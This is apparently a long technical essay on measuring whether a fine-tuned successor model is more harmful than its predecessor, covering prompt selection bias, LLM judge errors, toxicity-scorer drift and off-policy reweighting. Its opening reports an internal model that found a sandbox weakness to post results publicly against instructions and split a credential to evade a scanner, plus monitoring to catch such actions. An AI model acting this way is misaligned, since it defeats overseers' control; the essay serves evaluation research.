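Sometimes the successor fails because it can do more than the predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, it misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access.

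In one case, the model was competing in a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest rules asked for a submission on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the closed environment meant to prevent outside access, and then posted its results on GitHub. The same task had been harmless with every earlier model because they had given up on the submission. A test that stopped after a few minutes would have missed the failure in the new model too.

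In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access credential, so the model split the credential in two and reassembled it later. OpenAI argues that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even though nobody would approve the outcome. A prompt set in which the judge sees one short reply at a time can't reveal this kind of harm.

OpenAI built new evaluations from these incidents and added a monitor that follows the model's whole course of action. To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions and that the ones they missed were minor. OpenAI cautions in a footnote that the model may not repeat its original action in a replay, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction. If OpenAI had counted only how often the model misbehaved in the replays, the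 number might have fallen even without any safeguards.

### From 100 failures to 42 without any improvement

Another invented example shows how large such a fall can be. A developer runs the predecessor once on a large pool of prompts and keeps the 100 that draw a harmful reply. Forty of these prompts draw a harmful reply 90% of the time. The other sixty do so only 10% of the time, and were kept because they happened to draw one on that run. If the developer runs the same predecessor on the 100 prompts again, the expected number of harmful replies is 42.

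| Prompts kept | Chance of a harmful reply | Harmful replies in the stored run | Expected in a new run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.9 | 40 | 36 |
| 60 | 0.1 | 60 | 6 |
| 100 | | 100 | 42 |

When the prompts are rerun on the same model, the number of harmful replies falls from 100 to about 42. The stored count was 100 because the developer had discarded every prompt that drew a harmless reply, but the new run discards none. Chance typically moves the new total by about 3 in either direction, so almost any rerun would give between 33 and 51.

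Rarely failing prompts can make up most of such a set simply because the pool contains so many of them. A pool with 600 prompts that fail 10% of the time will yield about 60 failures in one run. In general, if $p$ is the predecessor's chance of failing on a prompt, the developer keeps that prompt with probability $p$. Among the prompts kept, the expected failure rate in a new run is then

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p]},$$

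with both averages taken over the pool. This equals 1 only if every prompt in the pool fails either always or never.

Suppose the successor gives 55 harmful replies to the 100 prompts, and the unchanged predecessor would give about 42 if rerun. The successor is worse on these prompts, but comparing it with the 100 harmful replies in the log would make it seem to have cut the harm almost by half. A live rerun therefore can't be fairly compared with a stored baseline if the stored replies determined which prompts to keep. The developer needs fresh replies from both models. If the predecessor is no longer available but the log has several replies per prompt, the developer can choose the prompts using one reply to each and calculate the baseline from the others.

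Fresh replies correct the baseline, but prompts selected because the predecessor failed on them are still unrepresentative. Suppose there are 1,000 prompts, and each model either always fails or always passes on each one. Each model fails on 50 prompts, but only 10 of these are the same. On the predecessor's 50 failures, the successor fails only 10 times, so it appears 80% better. On the successor's 50 failures, the predecessor would appear 80% better. The two models are equally harmful over the full 1,000 prompts, so a developer who wants to compare them overall must also keep the prompts that the predecessor passed.

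The same difficulty arises outside safety. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) describes language-understanding tests that had been filtered with a model to remove the easier items. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on one full test, but none scored above 45% when the filter used a strong model. Scores on a filtered set depend on the model used in the filter as well as on the models being tested.

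### What a fixed set still detects

The main argument for keeping a fixed prompt set is that many harms after fine-tuning are familiar. When Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors, its refusal rate on HarmBench fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. Although the training data were medical, the model began to answer requests about making illegal substances, which HarmBench was well suited to detect.

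*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, shows the value of giving a model the same prompts before and after fine-tuning. On this test, medical fine-tuning lowered the safety score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 5.60 to 4.50, and that of a 32-billion-parameter version from 6.40 to 4.85.

Even a very small prompt set can indicate how much a model has changed. Across the 104 models that Domingues and colleagues trained, the score on the eight standard questions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the average shift on their much larger test (1 would mean identical rankings). But the small set was poor at showing which behaviour had changed. Among pairs of models with identical scores on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. A developer can reasonably use a short fixed set to decide which successors need a closer look, but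 a good score isn't enough to clear one for release.

### Which prompts to add

The new prompts should cover what has changed since the old ones were written, starting with the successor's job. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) describes building safety tests for law and finance, where few standard ones existed. The researchers had a language model write 2,000 candidate prompts for each field, then selected 201 for law and 142 for finance by hand. Such prompts would fill the gap in the lending example. General harmful requests are still necessary, as the medical model shows.

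Other prompts should reproduce the style and subject matter of the fine-tuning data. The paired questions that Dubiński and colleagues used are a good example to follow, since comparing answers with and without the cue shows its effect. The predecessor should answer both versions too, in case the cue alone makes any model misbehave. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) were able to predict a model's alignment scores after narrow fine-tuning from its internal activations on the test questions before the fine-tuning. A developer with access to those activations might use them to choose the questions most likely to elicit misaligned answers.

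Prompt sets need further additions to cover new capabilities and new kinds of misuse. The benchmark *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), which its developers keep extending, gained 21 harm categories in its latest run, including the theft of model weights and autonomous cyberattacks. Incidents in actual use are another source of additions, though OpenAI's experience suggests that testing for some of them requires a long task in a realistic environment.

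A direct search for the successor's weaknesses can find failures that none of these sources suggest. But prompts kept because the successor failed on them once will make it look worse than it is. The developer should discard the replies used to select these prompts and collect new ones from both models. Reporting results on the old and new prompts separately preserves the comparison with earlier results.

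Harms are hardest to catch when the developer doesn't know what to look for. Dubiński and colleagues think that testers who haven't seen the harmful training data are unlikely to guess the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour. Seeing the data may not help either. In an experiment in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers trained a model on number sequences written by a misaligned model, after removing numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The training could still cause misalignment, and a developer who read the remaining numbers would not have known which prompts to add.

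## Scoring stored responses and what the score describes

Without generating new replies, a developer can use a response log to measure how often the predecessor did harm on the stored prompts, how well a judge agrees with human labels, and how verdicts change when someone replaces the judge or rewrites its policy (the written rules for what counts as harmful). The log can't show how often the successor does harm, but the last two measurements still matter to a developer who runs the successor on a fixed prompt set, because a judge has to label those replies too.

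### A procedure for each question

To measure the predecessor's harm rate, the developer has one version of the judge label every reply from the original run, or a random sample of them. A non-random selection, such as the replies that users complained about, can't be used to measure this rate.

To test a judge, people label a sample of stored replies without seeing the judge's verdicts, since seeing them would pull the labels towards agreement. The developer then calculates the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of harmful replies that it flags, and its *specificity*, the share of harmless replies that it passes. Overall agreement is a poor substitute when harm is rare. If 1% of replies are harmful, a judge that never flags anything agrees with people 99% of the time. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) points out that a new judge can label the same replies,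 so the human labels stay useful when the developer changes judges.

The developer measures the effect of a new judge or policy by running the old and new versions on the same replies and counting how many verdicts changed in each direction. Comparing only the totals can miss most of the changes. In the invented example, a stricter judge raised the count from 12 to 20 in 1,000 replies. It may have kept all 12 and added 8, or dropped 5 and added 13. Someone should read the replies whose verdicts changed. If the policy is new, people also have to relabel the sample, because some of the old labels may now be wrong.

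Errors can also cancel when a developer compares a judge with people. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of models that recommend items from a catalogue, the judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which together shifted the measured rate by only 4 percentage points.

### Old outputs with new scores

A well-documented case of a changed judge, from 2023, involves Perspective, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores the toxicity of text. Stanford's HELM benchmark used Perspective to score 37 language models, each of which wrote five continuations for each of the same 1,000 prompts. HELM added models over several months without updating the old scores, while Jigsaw kept retraining Perspective.

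Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the stored continuations with the version of Perspective available in April 2023. The share of toxic continuations changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. Ranked from least to most toxic, OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd, although neither the model nor its outputs had changed. Its toxic share fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%, but it moved that far because many models had similar scores. The new ranking is fairer because the same version of Perspective scored every model, but without human labels nobody can say which version was more accurate.

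The change was much larger for RealToxicityPrompts, the collection that supplied HELM's prompts. Perspective rated 21,744 of these prompts toxic in 2020 but only 11,676 in February 2023, a fall of 46%. With the newer version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 went the other way.

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that a benchmark keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever it adds a model. If the control scores change, the benchmark should rescore all the earlier models. This procedure works for any judge that another company can change without notice, but only if the developer has kept the replies as well as the verdicts.

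Comparing a new model's scores with old ones also requires the judge to remain available. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will close after 31 December 2026. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study the service, and they have released its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can still use those scores to study how Perspective behaved, but they won't be able to score a new model's replies with it.

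### Correcting for the judge's errors

The share of replies that a judge flags is not the harm rate, because the judge misses some harmful replies and flags some harmless ones. Write $f$ for the flagged share, $H$ for the true harm rate, and $Se$ and $Sp$ for sensitivity and specificity. The flagged replies are the harmful ones that the judge catches plus the harmless ones that it flags by mistake:

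$$f=Se\cdot H+(1-Sp)(1-H).$$

Solving for $H$ gives the correction:

$$H=\frac{f+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models used as judges.

Suppose a judge with a specificity of 0.99 flags 190 of 10,000 replies. The table shows what this implies for two values of the judge's sensitivity.

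| Sensitivity | Harmful replies caught | Harmless replies flagged | Harmful replies in total | Corrected harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91 | 99 | 101 | 1.01% |
| 0.60 | 92 | 98 | 153 | 1.53% |

In both cases, more than half of the flags are false alarms. When harm is this rare, a small error in specificity can matter more than a large one in sensitivity. With a sensitivity of 0.90, lowering the specificity from 0.99 to 0.985 cuts the corrected rate from 1.01% to 0.45%. At 0.98 the formula gives a negative harm rate, because such a judge would flag about 200 of 10,000 replies even if all were harmless.

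Specificity is also hard to measure this precisely. If the judge passes 495 of 500 replies that people have labelled harmless, the estimate is 0.99, give or take about 0.009. With that uncertainty alone, the corrected rate could be between 0.03% and 1.97%. Sensitivity is even harder to estimate, because a random sample of 500 replies from a log with a 1% harm rate contains only about five harmful ones.

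Published studies have run into this problem. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity for one film dataset was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge that had passed 91 of 94 negative examples, and set the corrected rate to zero whenever the judge flagged less than 3.2% of cases. This avoids negative rates, but such a zero means the rate is too low for the judge to measure. The same study resampled sensitivity and specificity along with the data when it computed confidence intervals, so that uncertainty about the judge widened the intervals. A developer who corrects a harm rate should do the same.

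### A judge tested on another model's replies

The correction requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the replies the developer is measuring. Values estimated from labels on the predecessor's replies may not hold for the successor, because a judge's sensitivity is an average over different kinds of harmful reply, and fine-tuning can change the mix.

Suppose the judge catches 95% of bluntly harmful replies but only 40% of those that surround the harmful content with warnings, and wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies. If 10 of every 11 harmful replies from the predecessor are blunt, but only 4 of every 11 from the successor are, the judge's sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.60 although the judge hasn't changed. Suppose the developer runs the successor to get new replies, and the judge flags 190 of 10,000 from each model. A developer who uses a sensitivity of 0.90 for both will report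 a harm rate of 1.01% before and after fine-tuning, but the successor's true rate is 1.53%, about 50% higher.

Fiedler shows that a shared correction can be badly wrong in practice. Two judge models marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known correct answers. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by Youden's $J = Se+Sp-1$, which is the denominator of the correction. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. On the biology questions, the judge Gemma 4 31B had a $J$ of 0.53 for Qwen's answers but only 0.18 for Gemma 3's.

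Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen in biology, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 11.5 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared values put it 21.8 points behind, with a 95% interval from 34.1 to 11.7 points behind. The correction made the comparison worse because dividing by a small $J$ magnifies any mismatch between the two models. Another method, which starts from each model's own human-labelled average and uses the judge's verdicts only to adjust it, correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overstated its lead at 13.7 points.

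Comparing the $J$ values can reveal this problem, but similar values don't rule it out. In mathematics, the same judge had a $J$ of 0.64 for Gemma 3 and 0.67 for Qwen, yet the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 5.7 points when the models were practically equal. These tests measured whether answers were correct, and a successor probably resembles its predecessor more than Gemma resembles Qwen, so the errors may be smaller in a comparison of harm after fine-tuning. I wouldn't rely on that without labels for both models, and Landesberg and Narayan also audit the judge on each new model.

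Some direct evidence comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compared four safety judges with human labels. One judge correctly classified 45% of a Llama model's replies to plain harmful requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's. Guessing would score 50%, because the researchers had balanced harmful and harmless replies. But they labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged. This left out most of the easy refusals, so the judges would probably do better on an ordinary log.

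### Replies that no longer make sense

Malformed replies may be new to a judge. Vishnubhotla and colleagues, for example, saw single-character replies after some fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B, each on five datasets: general instructions (Alpaca), school mathematics (GSM8K), science questions with written reasoning (Science10k), multiple-choice science (ARC) and true-or-false reading questions (BoolQ). Every checkpoint then answered 1,840 unsafe prompts from three published sources, and Llama Guard 3 judged the replies.

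The table shows the percentage of replies that Llama Guard classified as harmful, before fine-tuning and at the checkpoint that did best on each task. Alpaca is missing because it has no standard measure of accuracy.

| Model | Before | GSM8K | Science10k | ARC | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
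| Qwen3 8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

The harm rates of the two Qwen models rose sharply after training on ARC, which teaches a model to answer with one letter. Llama Guard labelled many of the single-character replies from one Qwen3 4B checkpoint unsafe. BoolQ trains models to give one-word answers, yet the harm rate of Qwen3 4B fell to 5.2% after that training. The contrast between ARC and BoolQ may be due more to how Llama Guard treats a lone letter or word than to a difference in safety.

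Nobody knows how much of the rise from 27.0% to 48.7% is real, because Vishnubhotla and colleagues read examples but didn't measure the judge's error rate against human labels. They recommend reporting perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is according to another language model, alongside any harm rate. In their results for Qwen3 4B, checkpoints with higher perplexity tended to have higher harm rates.

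A few such replies are enough to distort a corrected rate. Suppose a harmless successor gives a meaningless one-letter reply to 5% of prompts, and the judge flags 60% of those replies and 1% of the others. The judge then flags 3.95% of all replies. Correcting this figure with the judge's sensitivity (0.90) and specificity (0.99) on the predecessor's replies gives an estimated harm rate of 3.3%, although the true rate is zero.

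The choice of benchmark and judge affected Vishnubhotla and colleagues' conclusions even where incoherence was unlikely. After training on GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B was less harmful than the original on SORRY-Bench prompts but more harmful on a selection from BeaverTails. For the Alpaca checkpoints, they added a second judge, which decides whether a reply complies with the request. As training continued, Llama 3.2 1B became less harmful according to Llama Guard but more compliant according to the second judge. Both judges could be right, since a model can answer a dangerous question in a safe way. If a report doesn't name the judge's policy, readers can't tell whether it measured harmfulness or compliance.

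### A log built to test judges

A log for testing judges needs examples of every kind of reply the successor will produce, including rare harmful replies and malformed ones. Its proportion of harmful replies can be far from realistic, because sensitivity is calculated only on harmful replies and specificity only on harmless ones. A log for measuring the predecessor's harm rate, however, must preserve the proportions of the original run.

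Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) built a fixed response log for *HarmMetric Eval*. They gathered more than 22,000 harmful prompts from existing collections, grouped them by meaning and kept a representative subset. For each prompt in the subset, they assembled twelve replies for judges to score.

| Replies to each prompt | How the researchers obtained them |
|---|---|
| 2 harmful | Models without safety training answered the prompt directly |
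| 2 harmful | Safety-trained models answered under attacks meant to get round their training |
| 3 safe | A model wrote a refusal, a warning and a redirection to something harmless |
| 3 irrelevant | Harmful replies to unrelated prompts |
| 1 useless | The prompt, repeated |
| 1 useless | An empty agreement such as "Sure", with the rest cut off |

People checked that the harmful replies met the study's definition of harm, which requires a reply to be unsafe, relevant to the request and useful for carrying it out. A judge got full credit for a prompt only if it scored all four harmful replies above all eight others. It got half credit if it scored them above only the three safe replies, and between half and full credit if they tied with the irrelevant or useless ones.

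ROUGE-1 recall, a simple count of how many words from a reference harmful reply appear in the reply under test, scored highest, at 0.823 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best of four published sets of judging instructions for GPT-4o scored 0.750, the best classifier 0.613, and Llama Guard 0.112. Word counting may have scored well partly because refusals and empty agreements are short and can contain few of the reference's words.

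The classifiers' low scores understate how many harmful replies they catch, because missing one reply out of four loses all credit for a prompt. A judge that caught 65% of harmful replies, with independent misses, would catch all four only 18% of the time. The benchmark is therefore better for finding the kinds of reply that a judge misclassifies than for estimating the sensitivity used in the correction.

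The comparison kept the replies and the judge, GPT-4o, the same and varied only the four sets of instructions, so it isolates the effect of the judge's policy. Under instructions to treat irrelevant or unspecific replies as refusals, replies that repeated the prompt averaged 0.015 out of 1. Under a vaguer set, they averaged 4.66 out of 5, higher than the 4.01 for some of the truly harmful replies. A third set clearly states that an empty agreement is safe, but GPT-4o still gave such replies an average harm score of 0.961 out of 1. A successor that has merely learned to start its replies with "Sure" could therefore look more dangerous than it is.

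A developer can build a smaller log of this kind from the predecessor's stored replies, adding harmful and malformed ones from other models. The log should also include some of the successor's own replies, both flagged and unflagged, because nobody can foresee every way fine-tuning will change them. Labeling only the flagged replies reveals false alarms but not misses, and a random sample of the unflagged ones is a weak test for rare harms. If people read 300 of the 9,810 replies that the judge passed and find nothing harmful, the harm rate among all 9,810 could still be about 1% by the 3/n rule. The judge would then have missed about 98 harmful replies, roughly as many as it caught. To find them, the developer can have people start with the unflagged replies to the most dangerous prompts, or with those that a second judge flags.

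## Estimating the successor's harm rate from an earlier model's responses

Expert labels on the predecessor's replies may still help to evaluate the successor through *off-policy evaluation*, a statistical method that uses a record of one policy's decisions to estimate how well another would do. A *policy* is any rule for choosing an action, so a language model is a policy whose actions are replies. Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, apply the method to language models so that a new model doesn't always need a new human study. *OTROPE* (2026) adds that working from a log avoids the risk of trying an untested model on real users.

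The best argument for judging a successor from an earlier model's replies is that, under certain conditions, the resulting estimate of its harm rate is correct on average. A single estimate can still be very far from the true rate, especially when replies are long and harm is rare.

### Keeping only the replies that match

The simplest version comes from news recommendation. In *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) tested new rules for choosing which story to show each visitor to Yahoo's front page. They had a log of visits in which Yahoo had picked the story at random and recorded whether the visitor clicked. They kept the visits where the new rule would have chosen the story Yahoo showed, and discarded the rest. The click rate among the visits they kept is an unbiased estimate of the new rule's click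 rate, and it agreed well with live tests.

When a website has 20 stories to choose from, this *replay* method keeps about one visit in 20, which still leaves a busy site with enough data. A language model chooses among far more possible replies. If two models agree on each token (a word or piece of a word) 95% of the time, they will agree on a whole 200-token reply with probability $0.95^{200}$, or about once in 28,500 replies. A log of 1,000 replies would probably contain no match.

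Matching also gives the wrong answer if the logged replies weren't chosen uniformly at random. Suppose the predecessor answers a request with one fixed refusal 99% of the time and one fixed harmful reply 1% of the time, while the successor gives each of these replies half the time. If the developer draws one successor reply for each logged reply and keeps the matches, 49.5% of the rows match on the refusal and 0.5% on the harmful reply. The harm rate among the matches is therefore 1%, which is the predecessor's rate, not the successor's 50%.

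### Weighting every reply

The remedy is to keep every stored reply but count it more or less heavily, depending on how much more or less probable it is under the successor. Write $M(y\mid x)$ for the successor's probability of giving reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $M_0(y\mid x)$ for the predecessor's. The *importance weight* of the reply is

$$w(x,y)=\frac{M(y\mid x)}{M_0(y\mid x)}.$$

The estimated harm rate is the average of the judge's verdicts, each multiplied by its weight:

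$$\hat H=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w\big(x_i,y_i^{\text{old}}\big)\,h\big(x_i,y_i^{\text{old}}\big).$$

To see why this is unbiased, take one prompt and average over the replies that the predecessor might have given:

$$\sum_y M_0(y\mid x)\,\frac{M(y\mid x)}{M_0(y\mid x)}\,h(x,y)=\sum_y M(y\mid x)\,h(x,y).$$

The predecessor's probabilities cancel, leaving the successor's harm rate on that prompt. In the last example, the harmful reply has a weight of 0.50/0.01, or 50. It makes up 1% of the log, so the weighted average is 50%, which matches the successor's harm rate.

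The cancellation works only if the predecessor could have given every reply that the successor may give. Tamano (2025), in *DOLCE*, explains that when this condition fails, the log contains no information about the results of the missing actions. Here the missing part of the sum is

$$\sum_{y:\,M_0(y\mid x)=0}M(y\mid x)\,h(x,y).$$

Harm from replies missing from the log can't be negative, so any error from omitting it makes the successor look safer than it is. Tamano notes that safety constraints on the logged system are a common cause of gaps in the log. For example, if a filter replaced the predecessor's dangerous replies before they were logged, reweighting can't recover them.

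Language models usually satisfy the condition in theory, since they give every possible next token a nonzero probability. Sampling settings can violate it, because at temperature 0 the predecessor has only one possible reply to each prompt, and some other settings exclude improbable tokens. Even where the condition holds, a reply with a probability of one in a billion is unlikely to be in any log the developer has.

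### One harmful reply in a thousand

Suppose that on every prompt, the predecessor gives a harmful reply with probability 0.001 and the successor does so with probability 0.20. Each harmful reply in the predecessor's log then has a weight of 0.20/0.001, or 200, and each harmless one has a weight of 0.80/0.999, or about 0.80. A log of 1,000 replies contains one harmful reply on average, and each harmful reply adds 20 percentage points to the estimated harm rate.

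| Harmful replies in the log | Chance of such a log | Estimated harm rate | Average weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0% | 0.80 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 37% | 20% | 1.00 | 25 |
| 2 | 18% | 40% | 1.20 | 18 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 60% or more | 1.40 or more | about 16 |

The estimates average 20%, but their standard error is also 20 percentage points. More than a third of such logs would produce an estimated harm rate of zero for the successor. An estimate from a new run of 1,000 replies would have a standard error of 1.3 points, and the developer would need about 250,000 logged replies to match it.

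The last column shows the usual check on the weights. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted replies that would carry as much information:

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size is low when a few replies dominate the average. But when the log contains no harmful reply, all the weights are equal and the effective sample size is 1,000, the maximum, even though the estimate misses all of the successor's harmful replies. The log that happens to give the correct harm rate has an effective sample size of only 25.

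The average weight is a better warning in this case. It should be close to 1. A value of 0.80 means that a fifth of the successor's probability lies on replies missing from the log, but it does not show whether those replies are harmful. A common variant of the method divides by the sum of the weights, which keeps the estimate between 0 and 100%. This variant still gives zero for a log without harmful replies, and a developer who looks only at the rescaled weights will miss the warning. With long replies, the weights vary so much that their average is rarely informative.

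The difficulty isn't special to this extreme example. If $H_0$ is the predecessor's harm rate and $H$ the successor's, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $\mathbb{E}[w^2h]\ge H^2/H_0$, where the average is over the predecessor's replies. With independent rows, it follows that

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat H)\;\ge\;H\sqrt{\frac{1-H_0}{nH_0}}\;\approx\;\frac{H}{\sqrt{nH_0}}.$$

Since $nH_0$ is the expected number of harmful replies in the log, a developer who wants a standard error of a tenth of the harm rate needs a log with at least 100 harmful replies. In the earlier example with 12 and 47 harmful replies, reweighting the 12 to estimate the successor's 4.7% would give a standard error of at least 1.3 points, twice that of a new run. The standard error is this low only if every harmful reply has the same weight, which never happens with real replies.

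### How close the two models must be

The usual measure of how much two models' replies differ is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. For one prompt, it is

$$D(M\,\|\,M_0)=\sum_y M(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{M(y\mid x)}{M_0(y\mid x)}.$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the successor from the earlier model is the average logarithm of the importance weight over the successor's replies. It is zero if the models are identical, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. For a set of prompts, the developer averages the divergence over the prompts.

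Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) showed in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that accurate reweighting requires a sample of about $e^{D}$ in a fairly general setting, where $D$ is the divergence in nats between the two models' distributions over replies. Divergence adds up over the tokens of a reply, so the required sample grows very quickly with length. If two models differ by an average of 0.05 nats per token, a reply of 200 tokens has a divergence of 10 nats, and the log needs about 22,000 replies. At 400 tokens, it needs about 485 million.

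This rule can be far too optimistic about rare harm. In the worked example, the models differ by only 0.88 nats, so the rule gives a required sample of two or three replies, even though the predecessor complies harmfully only once in a thousand. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) attributes this to averaging the logarithms of the weights, which dampens the effect of rare, very large weights. The average squared weight, which doesn't dampen them, is about 41 in the example, so each logged reply provides about a fortieth as much information as a reply sampled from the successor itself.

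Closeness between the models does provide a limit on the successor's harm rate. Sorting replies into harmful and harmless discards detail, and this can only make two models look more alike. The divergence between the harm rates therefore can't exceed the divergence between the replies:

$$H\ln\frac{H}{H_0}+(1-H)\ln\frac{1-H}{1-H_0}\;\le\;D.$$

Solving for the largest possible $H$ when the predecessor's harm rate is 0.1% gives the following limits.

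| Divergence per reply, in nats | Highest possible harm rate of the successor |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.27% |
| 0.01 | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 3.7% |
| 1 | 22% |

A divergence of one nat per reply is small, equal to 0.005 nats per token in a 200-token reply, but it allows the harm rate to rise more than two-hundredfold. The rise reaches this limit only when the models differ solely in how often they do harm. Most fine-tuning also changes style and content, so the actual rise will usually be smaller, and the predecessor's harm rate may still be a useful forecast. But an evaluator can't lower the limit without knowing what the divergence consists of, because the worked example reaches it exactly.

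The predecessor's rate is uncertain. If 1,000 logged replies include no harmful ones, its rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the 3/n rule, and with a divergence of 0.1 nats the successor's could then be as high as about 5.2%. The developer must also measure the divergence on the safety prompts. Some training methods penalise divergence from the original model and so measure it, but only on the training prompts, where the models may differ less than on the safety prompts. Since the divergence is an average over the successor's replies, the natural way to measure it is to generate some of those replies, which the judge could then assess for harm directly.

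### A test with 4,961 prompts

Landesberg and Narayan tested reweighting on real language models, using 4,961 opening messages from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots. The log came from Llama 3.3 70B with a standard system prompt. They tried to estimate the average answer quality of this system and four others:

- a "clone", which was the same model and prompt with a different random seed
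- the same model with a modified system prompt
- the larger Llama 3.1 405B
- a model that gave deliberately unhelpful answers

GPT-5 and a much cheaper judge, GPT-4.1 nano, each scored every answer. The study treated GPT-5's scores as the truth and calibrated GPT-4.1 nano's scores against a sample of them. It then compared 13 estimation methods in 1,250 runs each, with between 500 and about 5,000 prompts.

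The main measure was how often a method put a pair of systems in the right order. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Method | Pairs in the right order | Best system identified |
|---|---|---|
| Stored replies, raw weights | 38.3% | 8.7% |
| Stored replies, stabilised weights | 47.1% | 19.0% |
| Fresh replies | 94.4% | 89.5% |

Raw weighting did worse than guessing. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 98% of the time, but only because they were about 0.7 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the advantage of fresh replies came from the replies themselves, since even the cheap judge's uncalibrated scores for them ranked 90.9% of pairs correctly.

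To stabilise the weights, Landesberg and Narayan replaced them with smoother ones that rise or fall steadily with the judge's score. They expected this to solve the problem, but although it greatly increased the effective sample size, the rankings were still no better than chance. To explain this, they measured *target-typicality coverage*, a form of output coverage. They calculated how improbable the new system's own replies were, per token, under that system, set a threshold that 90% of those replies met, and measured the share of stored replies that also met it.

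| System being evaluated | Effective sample size, raw weights | Effective sample size, stabilised weights | Target-typicality coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| Modified system prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% |
| Unhelpful model | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% |

After stabilisation, all four effective sample sizes look adequate, but only the clone meets the recommended minimum coverage of 70%. Stabilisation spreads weight evenly over the stored replies but does not add any that are typical of the new system. Changing only the system prompt, without fine-tuning, was enough to make the method unusable, reducing the effective sample size to about 30 of 4,961 replies.

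Errors in the probabilities could also explain the low effective sample size. The clone's weights should all have been 1, giving an effective sample size of 100%, so a figure of 26% means that the probabilities were unreliable. Landesberg and Narayan obtained them by *teacher forcing*, which means feeding each stored reply through the model and reading off the probability of every token. Rounding differences and variation in the hosting service can change these numbers slightly, and the errors build up over hundreds of tokens. Landesberg and Narayan say they can't cleanly separate this problem from poor coverage. A developer with both models on its own servers could probably reduce the errors. They also found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google didn't offer teacher forcing for their chat models, so someone who depends on other companies may be unable to use the method at all.

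Landesberg and Narayan also tested whether the judge's calibration on the logged system held for the other systems, by comparing the calibrated scores with GPT-5's. The average gap was close to zero for three systems. For the unhelpful model it was −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the calibrated judge had greatly overrated its answers. They recommend checking the calibration on each new system with 50 to 200 trusted labels and, if it fails, either recalibrating or withholding the absolute score.

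This is the most direct evidence on the question, but it concerns answer quality rather than harm, and it treats another language model's judgments as the truth. It is also a preprint, and Landesberg and Narayan offer software for the approach it recommends. Reweighting would probably do worse on harm than on average quality, because harmful replies are rare. Their coverage threshold could also be misleading for harm. In the worked example, 99.9% of the logged replies are harmless ones that the successor would often give too, so nearly the whole log could count as typical even if it contained none of the successor's harmful replies.

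Combining the log with fresh replies doesn't help much either. The *doubly robust* method predicts the quality of fresh replies, then uses weighted labels from the log to correct the predictions. It is unbiased if either the predictions or the weights are right. In Landesberg and Narayan's test, it ordered 94.1% of pairs correctly, slightly fewer than with fresh replies alone, because the weights added noise.

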